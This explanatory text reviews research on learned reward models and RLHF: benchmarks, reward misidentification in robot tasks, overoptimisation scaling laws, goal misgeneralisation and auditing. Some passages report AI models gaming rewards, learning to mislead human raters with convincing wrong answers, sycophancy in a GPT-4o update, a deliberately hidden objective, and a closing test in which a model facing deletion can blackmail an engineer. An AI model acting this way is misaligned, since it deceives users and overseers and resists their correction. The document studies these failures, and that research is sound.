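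More recent work on language models uses *sparse autoencoders*, networks that re-express another network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing. *SAFER* (2025) uses them to examine how reward models handle safety, and notes that earlier research had mostly studied how models generate text. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds one into the reward model so that people can trace each score to a small number of features. A reviewer could then see if a supposedly helpful answer got its score from a feature for bullet points, but would still have to interpret the feature correctly and decide whether rewarding it was a mistake.

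### Do benchmark scores predict good training?

Most developers check a language model's reward model more simply, by testing whether it prefers good answers to bad ones. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, collected 1,865 prompts on six subjects:

- factual accuracy;
- precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u";
- mathematics;
- safety;
- staying on topic;
- questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow.

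For most prompts, the reward model has to give its highest score to the one good answer out of four, so guessing would score 25 percent. The best model in the paper averaged 84.1 percent overall but scored only 66.3 percent on precise instructions.

Malik and colleagues then checked whether reward models with higher benchmark scores gave better results in use. One use is *best-of-N sampling*, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models choosing from 16 answers, the correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87.

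The benchmark predicted the results of reinforcement learning less well. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with 17 different reward models. Reward models with very low benchmark scores produced poor results, but suitable ones scoring anywhere from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good results. Some high-scoring reward models produced little improvement because their developers had started from a different family of language model than the one being trained, or had used different kinds of prompt. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient, and advise developers to copy the top-scoring model's training recipe rather than use the model itself.

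Other benchmarks can also be poor predictors of how well a reward model will work in training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse language models. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. Its ranking of reward models had a correlation of only 0.37 with their ranking after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two other benchmarks.

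Part of the explanation is that a benchmark counts every mistake equally, while training does not. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that some mistakes do no harm and others even help. In a simplified model of training, the tendency to give an answer y grows at the rate

π(y) · (r(y) − V),

where π(y) is how often the model currently gives that answer, r(y) is its score and V is the average score. Suppose a model gives an excellent answer (worth 1) 1 percent of the time, a mediocre one (0.5) 50 percent of the time and a useless one (0) otherwise. The average is 0.26. The excellent answer's rate is 0.01 × 0.74 = 0.0074, and the mediocre answer's is 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12, about 16 times higher. The model will mostly learn to be mediocre, at least for a long while.

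Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0. The average falls to 0.01, the mediocre answer's rate becomes slightly negative, and only the excellent answer becomes more common. A benchmark that compares mediocre answers with useless ones would count this as a mistake. A mistake about an answer that the language model almost never gives has hardly any effect. Shang and colleagues devised scores that weight mistakes by their likely harm. These scores usually predicted the results of training better than plain accuracy did, though sometimes still only weakly. So nobody can fully judge a reward model without knowing which language model it will train.

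A reward model can also choose the right answer for a bad reason. Some newer reward models write an explanation before giving their verdict, which lets people check for this. In an example from *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a user says that a presentation went terribly. The reward model correctly picks the kinder of two replies, but its explanation gives the bulleted list as the reason.

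Lai and colleagues compared two reward models whose scores differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. A language model trained with one kept improving, while a language model trained with the other got much worse even as its reward went up. The explanations gave some warning:

| Benchmark | Right verdict, wrong reason: model that trained well | Right verdict, wrong reason: model that trained badly |
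|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 36.9% | 62.4% |

Rewarding sound explanations as well as correct verdicts lowered these rates, and the resulting reward models produced better language models. However, Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, both wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the others matched them, so "wrong reason" partly means a reason that differs from Gemini's. A written explanation also may not reflect what produced the verdict.

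### Inferring a finished model's goal

Even a good reward model may train a language model that pursues something else, so it is worth examining the finished model too. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, treat its answers as demonstrations and infer what reward would explain them. Instead of a single estimate, they calculate an approximate posterior over rewards, in three stages:

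1. They collect pairs of answers to the same prompts, one from the trained model and one from the model before training. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features taken from a language model's internal representation of the text, and use the Bradley-Terry formula to infer the weights.
2. They add the data in five rounds and check that the posterior narrows. They also check that it is less certain about unusual text, such as text with irrelevant keywords inserted.
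3. They train the original model on the average inferred reward and compare the result with training on the true one.

In the main experiment, the true reward came from a program that detects toxic language. Training on the reward inferred after two or more rounds reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward. A model trained on the first round's reward avoided toxic words by going off topic, repeating itself or breaking off. The audit therefore distinguished an inferred reward that was ready to use from one that wasn't. On a second task, judging helpfulness, the inferred reward agreed with the true one on about 73 percent of pairs, and using a much larger language model hardly improved this.

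The evidence from the second stage is weaker than it looks. Bou and colleagues report a correlation of 0.989 between the audit's uncertainty about a text and how unusual the text was. But in a weighted sum, uncertainty about the weights adds more uncertainty to the total as the features move further from their average, so the formula itself produces much of this correlation. The posterior would probably also narrow as data arrived even if the assumed form of the reward were wrong, just as the ice-cream robot grew more certain of vanilla.

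The third stage is more convincing because it tests how a model behaves after training on the inferred reward. However, it compares that model with one trained on the true reward, which an auditor of a real chatbot would not have. The auditor could still train a model on the inferred reward and check whether it behaved like the chatbot. If it did, the inferred reward would reproduce the chatbot's behaviour on the prompts the auditor tried, but the chatbot might have a different goal that affects its behaviour only on other prompts.

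## Does a reward that predicts human choices well produce the behaviour people wanted?

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used people's comparisons of video clips to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the hand instead learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping because people couldn't judge depth in a flat image. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge distance.

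The reward in that case may have predicted people's choices quite well, because the people were mistaken about what they saw. Later researchers removed this problem by using simulated judges that followed a known true reward. Rewards learned from these judges' choices often still produced bad behaviour.

### The spoon behind the head

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. In the second task, a robot arm feeds a person with a spoon, and in the third, it scratches an itch on a person's arm.

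For each task, the researchers took a skilled policy and made it act at random between 0% and 100% of the time. This gave them 324 recordings, ranging from expert to very poor. They paired every recording with every other, and a program labelled the resulting 52,326 comparisons using the true reward. A neural network learned a reward from the labels, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then trained a new policy on that reward for a million steps.

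| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Tien and colleagues ruled out the usual explanations for a result like this. The network had not just memorised its data, because they measured its accuracy on recordings it had never seen. The algorithm could learn the tasks, since it succeeded with the true reward. It had also found behaviour that scored well on the learned reward. In the feeding task, the bad policy scored 277 on the learned reward and the good one scored 124, while on the true reward they scored −27 and 129.

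The feeding robot went wrong because nearly all the recordings showed the spoon in front of the person's face. Suppose the spoon is x centimetres in front of the mouth. A reward of −|x| and a reward of −x both give −30 points at 30 centimetres, −10 at 10 centimetres and 0 at the mouth, so comparisons between these recordings fit both rewards equally well. At 20 centimetres behind the mouth, x is −20, so the first reward gives −20 points and the second gives +20, which is more than it gives for reaching the mouth. The network learned something like the second reward, and the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

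This resembles the coffee robot's confusion between a rug and a sleeping baby, which did no harm until somebody moved the rug. Here the environment stayed the same, but the policy moved out of the situations where the two rewards agreed because the wrong reward was higher elsewhere. Researchers call any such change between the situations a model was trained on and those it later meets a *distribution shift*.

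In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun very fast. In the recordings, higher speeds went with slightly higher rewards, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. This made little difference at ordinary speeds, but the policy could increase its speed until the bonus outweighed everything else. The network had correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach in the recordings, but no folded arm in them spun that fast.

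### Better test scores, worse policies

More comparisons helped in the feeding task, where success rose from 6 percent with 780 comparisons to 44 percent with 7,140 and 60 percent with 52,326. In the other two tasks, success never exceeded 10 percent.

Tien and colleagues then changed one thing at a time. Removing irrelevant measurements, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the policies in Reacher. It didn't help in the feeding task, because there the network was misusing a relevant measurement, the spoon's position relative to the mouth.

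Adding mistakes to the labels made the policies much worse while test accuracy stayed high. Some rewards that were 99.5 percent accurate on held-out comparisons produced worse policies than rewards that were 98.5 percent accurate and were trained on less data. On the training recordings for the feeding task, a reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than one learned from perfect labels (an EPIC distance of 0.136 against 0.165). In the situations that the trained policies visited, it was farther away (0.164 against 0.130). A larger network also matched the true reward better on the recordings but worse during reinforcement learning.

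In another feeding experiment, the researchers hid the food from the reward model. The robot's success rate fell from 97 percent to 4 percent, because it spilled the food and then brought the empty spoon to the person's mouth. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 percent of the time without seeing the food either, so the problem was that the reward model couldn't learn to judge the task without this information.

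Itch scratching was hard for a different reason. A good scratch requires the tool to touch the right spot, move between one contact and the next, and not press too hard. The reward model had all the necessary measurements but never learned to combine them, even with more data, a larger network and perfect labels. Performance improved dramatically once the researchers added a feature that recorded whether the robot had scratched. Designers can supply such a feature only if they already know what the reward model has failed to learn.

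### Training a second policy on the same reward

Christiano and colleagues train the reward and the policy together. When the policy exploits a flaw in the reward, people see the resulting behaviour and can correct the reward in their next comparisons. Good behaviour at the end of training therefore doesn't show that the final reward would train a new policy to do the task from scratch.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* by freezing the finished reward and using it to train a new policy from scratch. They call the original policy the *sampler* and the new one the *relearner*. In one of their environments, HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. The reward always came from 2,000 comparisons, but the sampler's total practice varied from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each amount of practice, they repeated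 the reward learning ten times and trained five relearners on each reward. Samplers that practised more ran better, but the relearners trained on their rewards ran worse.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that this happened because a skilled sampler produces mostly good runs for people to compare. The reward then learns to distinguish a good run from a slightly better one, but learns little about how to get from flailing to running, and a new policy starts by flailing. Tien and colleagues also tried a version of HalfCheetah, and when they used at least 7,140 comparisons of recordings that ranged from random to expert, the learned reward ranked policies roughly as the true reward did. They had more data and a task whose reward depends mainly on forward speed, so the two studies aren't directly comparable, but the result fits the idea that a reward has to be trained on bad behaviour as well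 as good.

The cause was easier to see in a grid of 20 by 20 squares, with an inside and an outside room joined by a narrow doorway. The agent earned reward for staying inside. Samplers usually stayed there, so the reward model had few examples from outside and accidentally gave some outside squares very high scores. With a single network as the reward, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing.

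Averaging the scores of five networks fixed this, and every relearner then did at least as well as its sampler. The networks make their accidental errors in different places. If one network gives an outside square 30 points and the other four give it 0, the average is only 6. The samplers performed about equally well with one network or five, so nobody watching only the samplers would have noticed the difference.

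Such failures don't always occur. In a smaller room of 10 by 10 squares, extra practice for the sampler did not clearly harm the relearners. But the problem also occurs outside toy environments. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) had earlier frozen their learned rewards for video games and found that new policies exploited them.

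Someone who only wants a robot to run could keep the sampler and discard the reward, but McKinney and colleagues argue that this method has learned a policy and not a reward function. Keeping the sampler isn't an option in the basic two-stage RLHF recipe, because the reward model is finished before the policy starts training on it. The policy is a kind of relearner, although it starts as a competent language model and not from scratch.

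### One rare mistake

These experiments leave open whether a sufficiently accurate reward would be safe. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that it would be, but also that the required accuracy may be unattainable.

Suppose the coffee robot can also climb in through the study window, which spills all the coffee and is worth 0 points. Its reward model learned from a large set of recorded trips and makes one mistake:

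| Route | Share of recorded trips | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 60% | 8 | 8 |
| Rug | 39.9% | 5 | 5 |
| Window | 0.1% | 0 | 9 |

The average error is 0.001 × 9 = 0.009 points. If we tested the reward model on fresh pairs of trips, only about one pair in 500 would include the window, so the model would be about 99.8 percent accurate. But the best policy under this reward is to climb through the window every time, which loses 8 points a trip, the largest regret possible.

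The window looks better than the hallway only if the reward model overrates it by more than 8 points, which adds at least 0.008 points to the average error. Any reward model with a smaller average error would send the robot down the hallway. But if the window appeared in only one trip in a million, the average error would have to be below 0.000008 points to guarantee that the robot takes the hallway.

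Fluri and colleagues' general guarantee has the same form. The policy's regret stays below L if

ε < ((1 − γ) / √2) · (range of J / range of R) · min D · L.

Here ε is the average error, as a share of the range of the true reward R. J is the total discounted reward that a policy earns, and L is the tolerable regret, as a share of the largest possible regret. The important term is min D, which is how often the rarest combination of situation and action appears in the data. For the coffee robot, the formula requires an average error below about 0.006 points, close to the exact answer of 0.008. In a realistic task with a vast number of situations, min D is tiny, and so is the error that the formula allows.

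If we instead fix the allowed error in advance, say at 1 percent, a reward model within that limit isn't guaranteed to produce good behaviour for many realistic datasets. Whenever a bad policy's actions make up less than 1 percent of the data, a reward model can stay within the limit and still rate that policy as the best. Collecting different data may not help either. If there are 100 bad policies whose actions never overlap, the actions of at least one will make up 1 percent or less of any dataset.

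In an online summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri imagines a chatbot that has learned to refuse dangerous requests. A harmful answer can be written in countless styles, for instance with a cat emoji in place of every space. Some of these styles will be almost absent from the training data, so a reward model could give a high reward to a harmful answer in one of them with almost no effect on its measured error.

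RLHF's penalty for straying from the starting policy helps with small mistakes in the learned reward. Suppose the coffee robot starts with the habits in the recorded trips. Under the standard penalty at strength 1, training multiplies each route's probability by e raised to its learned reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If the learned reward for the window is 9, the robot uses the window on only 0.4 percent of trips. If it is 20, the robot does so on 99.6 percent, although the average error is still only 0.02 points. The reward model's accuracy on pairs of trips is also unchanged, since it gets the same pairs wrong. Fluri and colleagues prove that high regret remains possible for RLHF with this penalty if every prompt has some bad answer that the starting model gives rarely enough.

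These worst-case theorems show that a dangerous reward model could pass the test, not that training is likely to produce one, and neural networks often do much better than the worst case. Tien and colleagues' experiments are still a reason for caution, because ordinary training produced their bad rewards without anyone deliberately introducing a mistake.

### Searching against human judgments

The same problem appeared in recent experiments with labels from real people. In *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026), a simulated robot first learned a policy by imitation. At every step, it generated 256 variations on the policy's plan, scored them with a learned reward and carried out a weighted average of them. Under *hard search*, nearly all the weight goes to the highest-scoring plans.

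In one task, the robot had to open a drawer. The imitation policy opened it in 10 runs out of 10, and hard search with the true reward earned more points than the imitation policy. One of the researchers then compared 300 pairs of clips without knowing their true scores. A reward learned from these comparisons reached 97 percent accuracy on held-out comparisons, the highest of any in the study. When hard search used this learned reward, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs, and the hand made its pulling motion about 10 centimetres short of the handle.

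The person couldn't choose between the clips in 55 of the 300 pairs. When the researchers used the true reward to rank the clips in all 300 pairs, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. It did equally well when they left out 55 pairs at random. But when they left out the 55 that the person couldn't judge, it never opened the drawer, even though every remaining pair was ranked correctly. A robot choosing among slight variations of one plan needs a reward that correctly orders options that look nearly the same to a person, and a high score on the clear cases shows little about whether a reward can do this.

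Another reward, learned from 500 simulated comparisons, was 88 percent accurate on held-out pairs. But among the plans the robot was choosing between, the reward's scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true scores.

Bakshi and Bose also prove a limit on the damage:

|true gain − predicted gain| ≤ σ · s,

where σ is how much the reward's error varies across the plans, and s measures how far the search moves from treating all plans equally. Averaging the best 64 of 256 plans gives an s of about 1.7, while taking the single best gives about 16. If σ is half a point, a predicted gain could therefore be wrong by up to 0.9 points in the first case and 8 in the second.

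Search sometimes helps. In the window-opening task, hard search with a learned reward beat uniform averaging at every number of labels the researchers tried. Language models also tend to get worse under stronger optimisation.

### A correct reward and the wrong goal

A policy can also pursue the wrong goal when the reward is right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to collect a coin worth 10 points. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

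In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one it was trained for. In one maze, an agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner still went there when the cheese was elsewhere. In another maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time.

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when that goal doesn't perfectly match the right one in training. One agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key made sense. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless.

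Anyone who knows the training reward can tell this failure apart from those that Tien and colleagues found. The agent that runs past the coin scores badly on its training reward. The robot that moves the spoon behind a person's head scores very well on its training reward, so the fault lies in the reward. A machine trained on human feedback could have both problems if its reward was wrong and its policy also learned the wrong lesson from that reward.

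More varied training helped in CoinRun. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But the designers knew which two goals the agent might confuse, so they knew what to vary.

### Remedies

Learning a reward from more varied comparisons has the same limitation, and one response is to ask people for their reasons. Suppose somebody always prefers a robot to pick up a large red box over a small blue one. The person can say whether size or colour matters, which a reward model can't learn from those choices alone. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) splits the reward into a part that matches the stated reason and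 a remainder, then trains the first part to explain the choice. The resulting rewards were up to 1.5 times as accurate as those from other methods when features such as size and colour no longer varied together. The method requires people to state the reason that matters, and someone comparing spoons in front of a face would not think to mention the back of the head.

Another approach is to choose comparisons more carefully. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) gave an agent a glass of water that stopped rippling when the agent stood still. Successful recordings ended with calm water, so a reward model could learn to reward calm water instead of the intended goal. Their method selects the recordings likely to be most informative and places each in a complete ranking. In a task with lava to avoid, it earned 17.7 points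 on average, against 8.7 for the standard method, which sometimes learned the false goal. Each method was run only five times, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

Designers can also make the machine more cautious, but the results are mixed. Tien and colleagues penalised policies for leaving the situations covered by the training data, and performance got worse because the policies exploited the penalty too. Bakshi and Bose lowered the reward wherever five reward networks disagreed. Policies trained this way opened the drawer in 10 of 10 runs when the labels were simulated, but in only 1 of 10 when the labels came from a person. Networks trained on the same labels share many mistakes, and their disagreement understated the true error by a factor of up to 2.8.

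The most promising remedy is to ask people about what the machine does after it has learned. In the drawer task, Bakshi and Bose used half of their 500 simulated comparisons on the robot's own attempts. With this change and the penalty for disagreement, the robot opened the drawer every time. It earned more than the imitation policy and about as much as it had with 2,000 comparisons of older recordings.

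Repeatedly collecting new comparisons doesn't always work, however. Tien and colleagues added comparisons of the latest policy's behaviour and retrained in each of 50 rounds, but the policy remained poor. This may be partly because they adjusted the existing reward and policy only briefly in each round.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, had more success with a method that begins from a flawed, hand-written reward. In their traffic simulation, for example, a reward for high average speed led self-driving cars to block a slip road so that nobody else could join the motorway. Each round of the method has three steps:

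1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Ask for comparisons between its behaviour and that of a safe reference policy, which need not be very good.
3. Correct the reward, preferably by lowering it for the rejected behaviour and not by raising it for the preferred behaviour.

In simulations of traffic, pandemic lockdowns, insulin treatment and a small gardening game, this method matched or beat every alternative, and new policies trained on the repaired rewards also did well. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that a policy that has stopped changing between rounds is at least as good as the reference policy, if the judgments are of a certain kind and contain no errors. A stable policy is better evidence here than in the demonstrations where the coffee robot kept seeing the same errand, because the judgments in each round are about what the current policy does. But training for longer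 on the repaired insulin reward eventually made the treatment worse.

Bakshi and Bose's safest method decides how hard to search by checking the learned reward against 100 ranked pairs of the robot's own plans. When the pairs were ranked by the true reward, the robot succeeded in every run of the drawer task and kept about 94 percent of the imitation policy's points. It did this by hardly searching when the learned reward was poor. When the researcher whose labels had trained the reward ranked the pairs instead, the robot relied too heavily on the reward and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. When the other researcher ranked them, it barely searched and opened the drawer every time.

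## What do language models trained on human feedback show?

A language model trained by RLHF usually keeps no explicit probabilities over what people want, unlike the machine in an assistance game. It may still ask a user what they meant, but probably because such answers scored well in training. It stops learning from feedback when its developer freezes the weights, whether or not it has learned the intended goal. We can ask whether the training produced the behaviour people wanted, and whether anybody could tell if it did.

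### When the true score starts to fall

A reward model with a tiny average error can still rate the worst policy highest, as in the example of the coffee robot that went through the window. That example was a worst case, whereas *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what normally happens as a language model is optimized more strongly for a learned reward.

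Measuring this with people would have taken a huge number of judgments, so the researchers used a large reward model in their place and called its score the *gold* reward. They used this score to label pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as better. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels. Each smaller model's score was a *proxy* reward, and the researchers optimised a language model's answers for it using either reinforcement learning or best-of-N sampling.

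The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. This is *overoptimisation*. If d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-N: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly it bends back down. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 (invented values, chosen for easy arithmetic). For best-of-N, the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives:

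| Answers to choose from | d | Gain, α · d | Loss, β · d² | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.43 | 1.48 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 2.50 | 0.66 |

With these values, choosing from about 100 answers works best, and choosing from 60,000 is worse than choosing from ten. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-N curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then checked it on 60,000. The curve still fit, which is much better evidence for it than if they had fitted it afterwards.

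Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus noise that varies just as much. An answer with a proxy score 2 points above average is then, on average, 1 point better by the gold score, and an answer 4 points above average is 2 points better. Noise makes the gains smaller than the proxy score suggests, but it doesn't turn them into losses. For the gold score to fall, the proxy has to be wrong in a consistent direction about unusual answers. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for instance, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Gao and colleagues attribute α's shortfall mostly to noise and β mostly to consistent error.

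Larger proxies and more data both helped, though below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from training because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point. This is mildly reassuring, but the paper covers only two model sizes and warns that a model capable of deliberately manipulating its reward could break the pattern.

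The usual safeguard is a penalty for straying from the starting model. At any given distance from that model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so it did no more than stopping early would have done. The researchers add that this may depend on the training settings. Fresh feedback looks more useful. They calculate that replacing the reward model k times during reinforcement learning, with new comparisons each time, would add β · d · log k to the final score. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which they didn't test.

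### How much does more data buy?

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how these curves depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one, and it isn't encouraging. In their model the gain over the starting policy can never exceed

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is how much the quality of answers varies, K is the limit on the divergence from the starting policy, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt.

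The data limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about any others. Even someone who learned exactly which of those answers was best could gain no more than the gap between the best of 2M random draws and the average draw, and that gap grows extremely slowly with M. If every answer suits every prompt, 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most about 3.9σ, and a million allow at most about 5.4σ, which is less than 40 percent more.

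They tested the rule with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, the square root of log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the best gold score reached, while a straight line in M explained 57.1 percent. Log M without the square root explained 99.0 percent, and it fit slightly better than the square root when the labels were noisy. The results are therefore strong evidence of steeply diminishing returns but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

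Developers should let K grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which means raising it by about 2.3 when they have ten times as many. They risk overoptimisation if they raise K more than this and waste feedback if they raise it less.

Aouad and colleagues cite Rafailov and colleagues (2024), who found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. They also cite Huang and colleagues (2025) among those who have reduced the damage by scoring unfamiliar answers more pessimistically.

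Both scaling studies used a reward model in place of people, so they show how a proxy diverges from its labels but not what happens when the labels are wrong.

### Convincing the rater

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied that second problem in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained language models with ordinary RLHF on tasks where the right answer was known, and asked real people to judge the models' answers from before and after training.

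In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. One reward model had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and another from users' comparisons of chatbots' answers on the website Chatbot Arena. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. There weren't enough human judgments to train a reward model for programs, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, which is roughly how the students had judged programs in a pilot study.

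| | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were barely more correct than before. With the task-specific reward, the readers got 58.5 percent of two-option questions wrong, more than the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

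The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't being careless. The answers had become harder to judge. The reading model's arguments for wrong answers had often contained contradictions or irrelevant made-up evidence, but after training they were consistent and the made-up statistics were relevant. Wrong programs became more tangled, with fewer separate functions, so the students had to rely on testing, and the programs passed the students' tests. In one case, the program written after training passed 26.8 percent of the full set of tests, against 58.3 percent for the one written before training, but the earlier program was the one that failed as soon as a student tried it.

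When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from the reward rather than the training algorithm. A method that looks for signs of deception in a network's internal activity had been almost perfect at detecting bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' models.

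The models were small by today's standards and the judges were short of time, so the exact figures may not carry over to current systems. Judges with unlimited time would surely catch more errors. But developers collect a lot of feedback from people who spend even less time on it, such as users who click a button under an answer.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI's best-documented failure of this kind began with such a button. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the updated model flattered them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

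During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines many reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also included changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy* (telling people what they want to hear).

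The update then went through the usual review:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None existed in the release process |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of this work had produced a test that could block a release. The company went ahead with the release because the numbers were favourable, despite its experts' unease, and later said this was "the wrong call".

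The users in the trial judged answers by the same standard that the new signal had trained the model to meet, so their approval couldn't reveal what was wrong with that standard. Users give a thumbs-up for how an answer feels at the time, before they can see what happens if they take flattering advice. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

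By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see the problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the metrics look good. OpenAI didn't need the model's cooperation for any of this, because it ran the model on its own servers and still had the old weights. GPT-4o had learned the wrong thing but was easy to replace, a combination that people debating fully updated deference tend to overlook.

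OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It published no experiment in which it retrained the model without the thumbs signal, so we don't know how much each change contributed.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

Users noticed the flattery within days because it was in every conversation. A less conspicuous goal would be harder to catch. To find out how much harder, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues deliberately gave a model a bad goal and asked other researchers to find it (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025).

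Researchers trained a language model to do whatever reward models rate highly, including things that people wouldn't want. They first trained it on invented documents describing flaws in reward models, such as a supposed tendency to rate recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The model went on to exploit others that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned the general aim and not just specific tricks.

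Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three that could examine its weights and training data found the hidden objective. Between them they used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to provoke odd behaviour. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not find the objective.

This is a success for auditing, and it also suggests that access matters a great deal, though one failed team is weak evidence. The successful teams had the advantage of training data containing documents that more or less stated the objective. Auditors should not count on this, because if a model picked up a bad goal by accident, from thousands of slightly mistaken ratings, there would be no such document to find.

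### Which training carries over?

The model in that experiment learned a whole character from a few of its traits. Anthropic has tried to use the same effect for good. In tests from 2025, its Claude 4 models and other companies' models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, an AI system about to be wiped discovers that the engineer responsible is having an affair, and can blackmail him.

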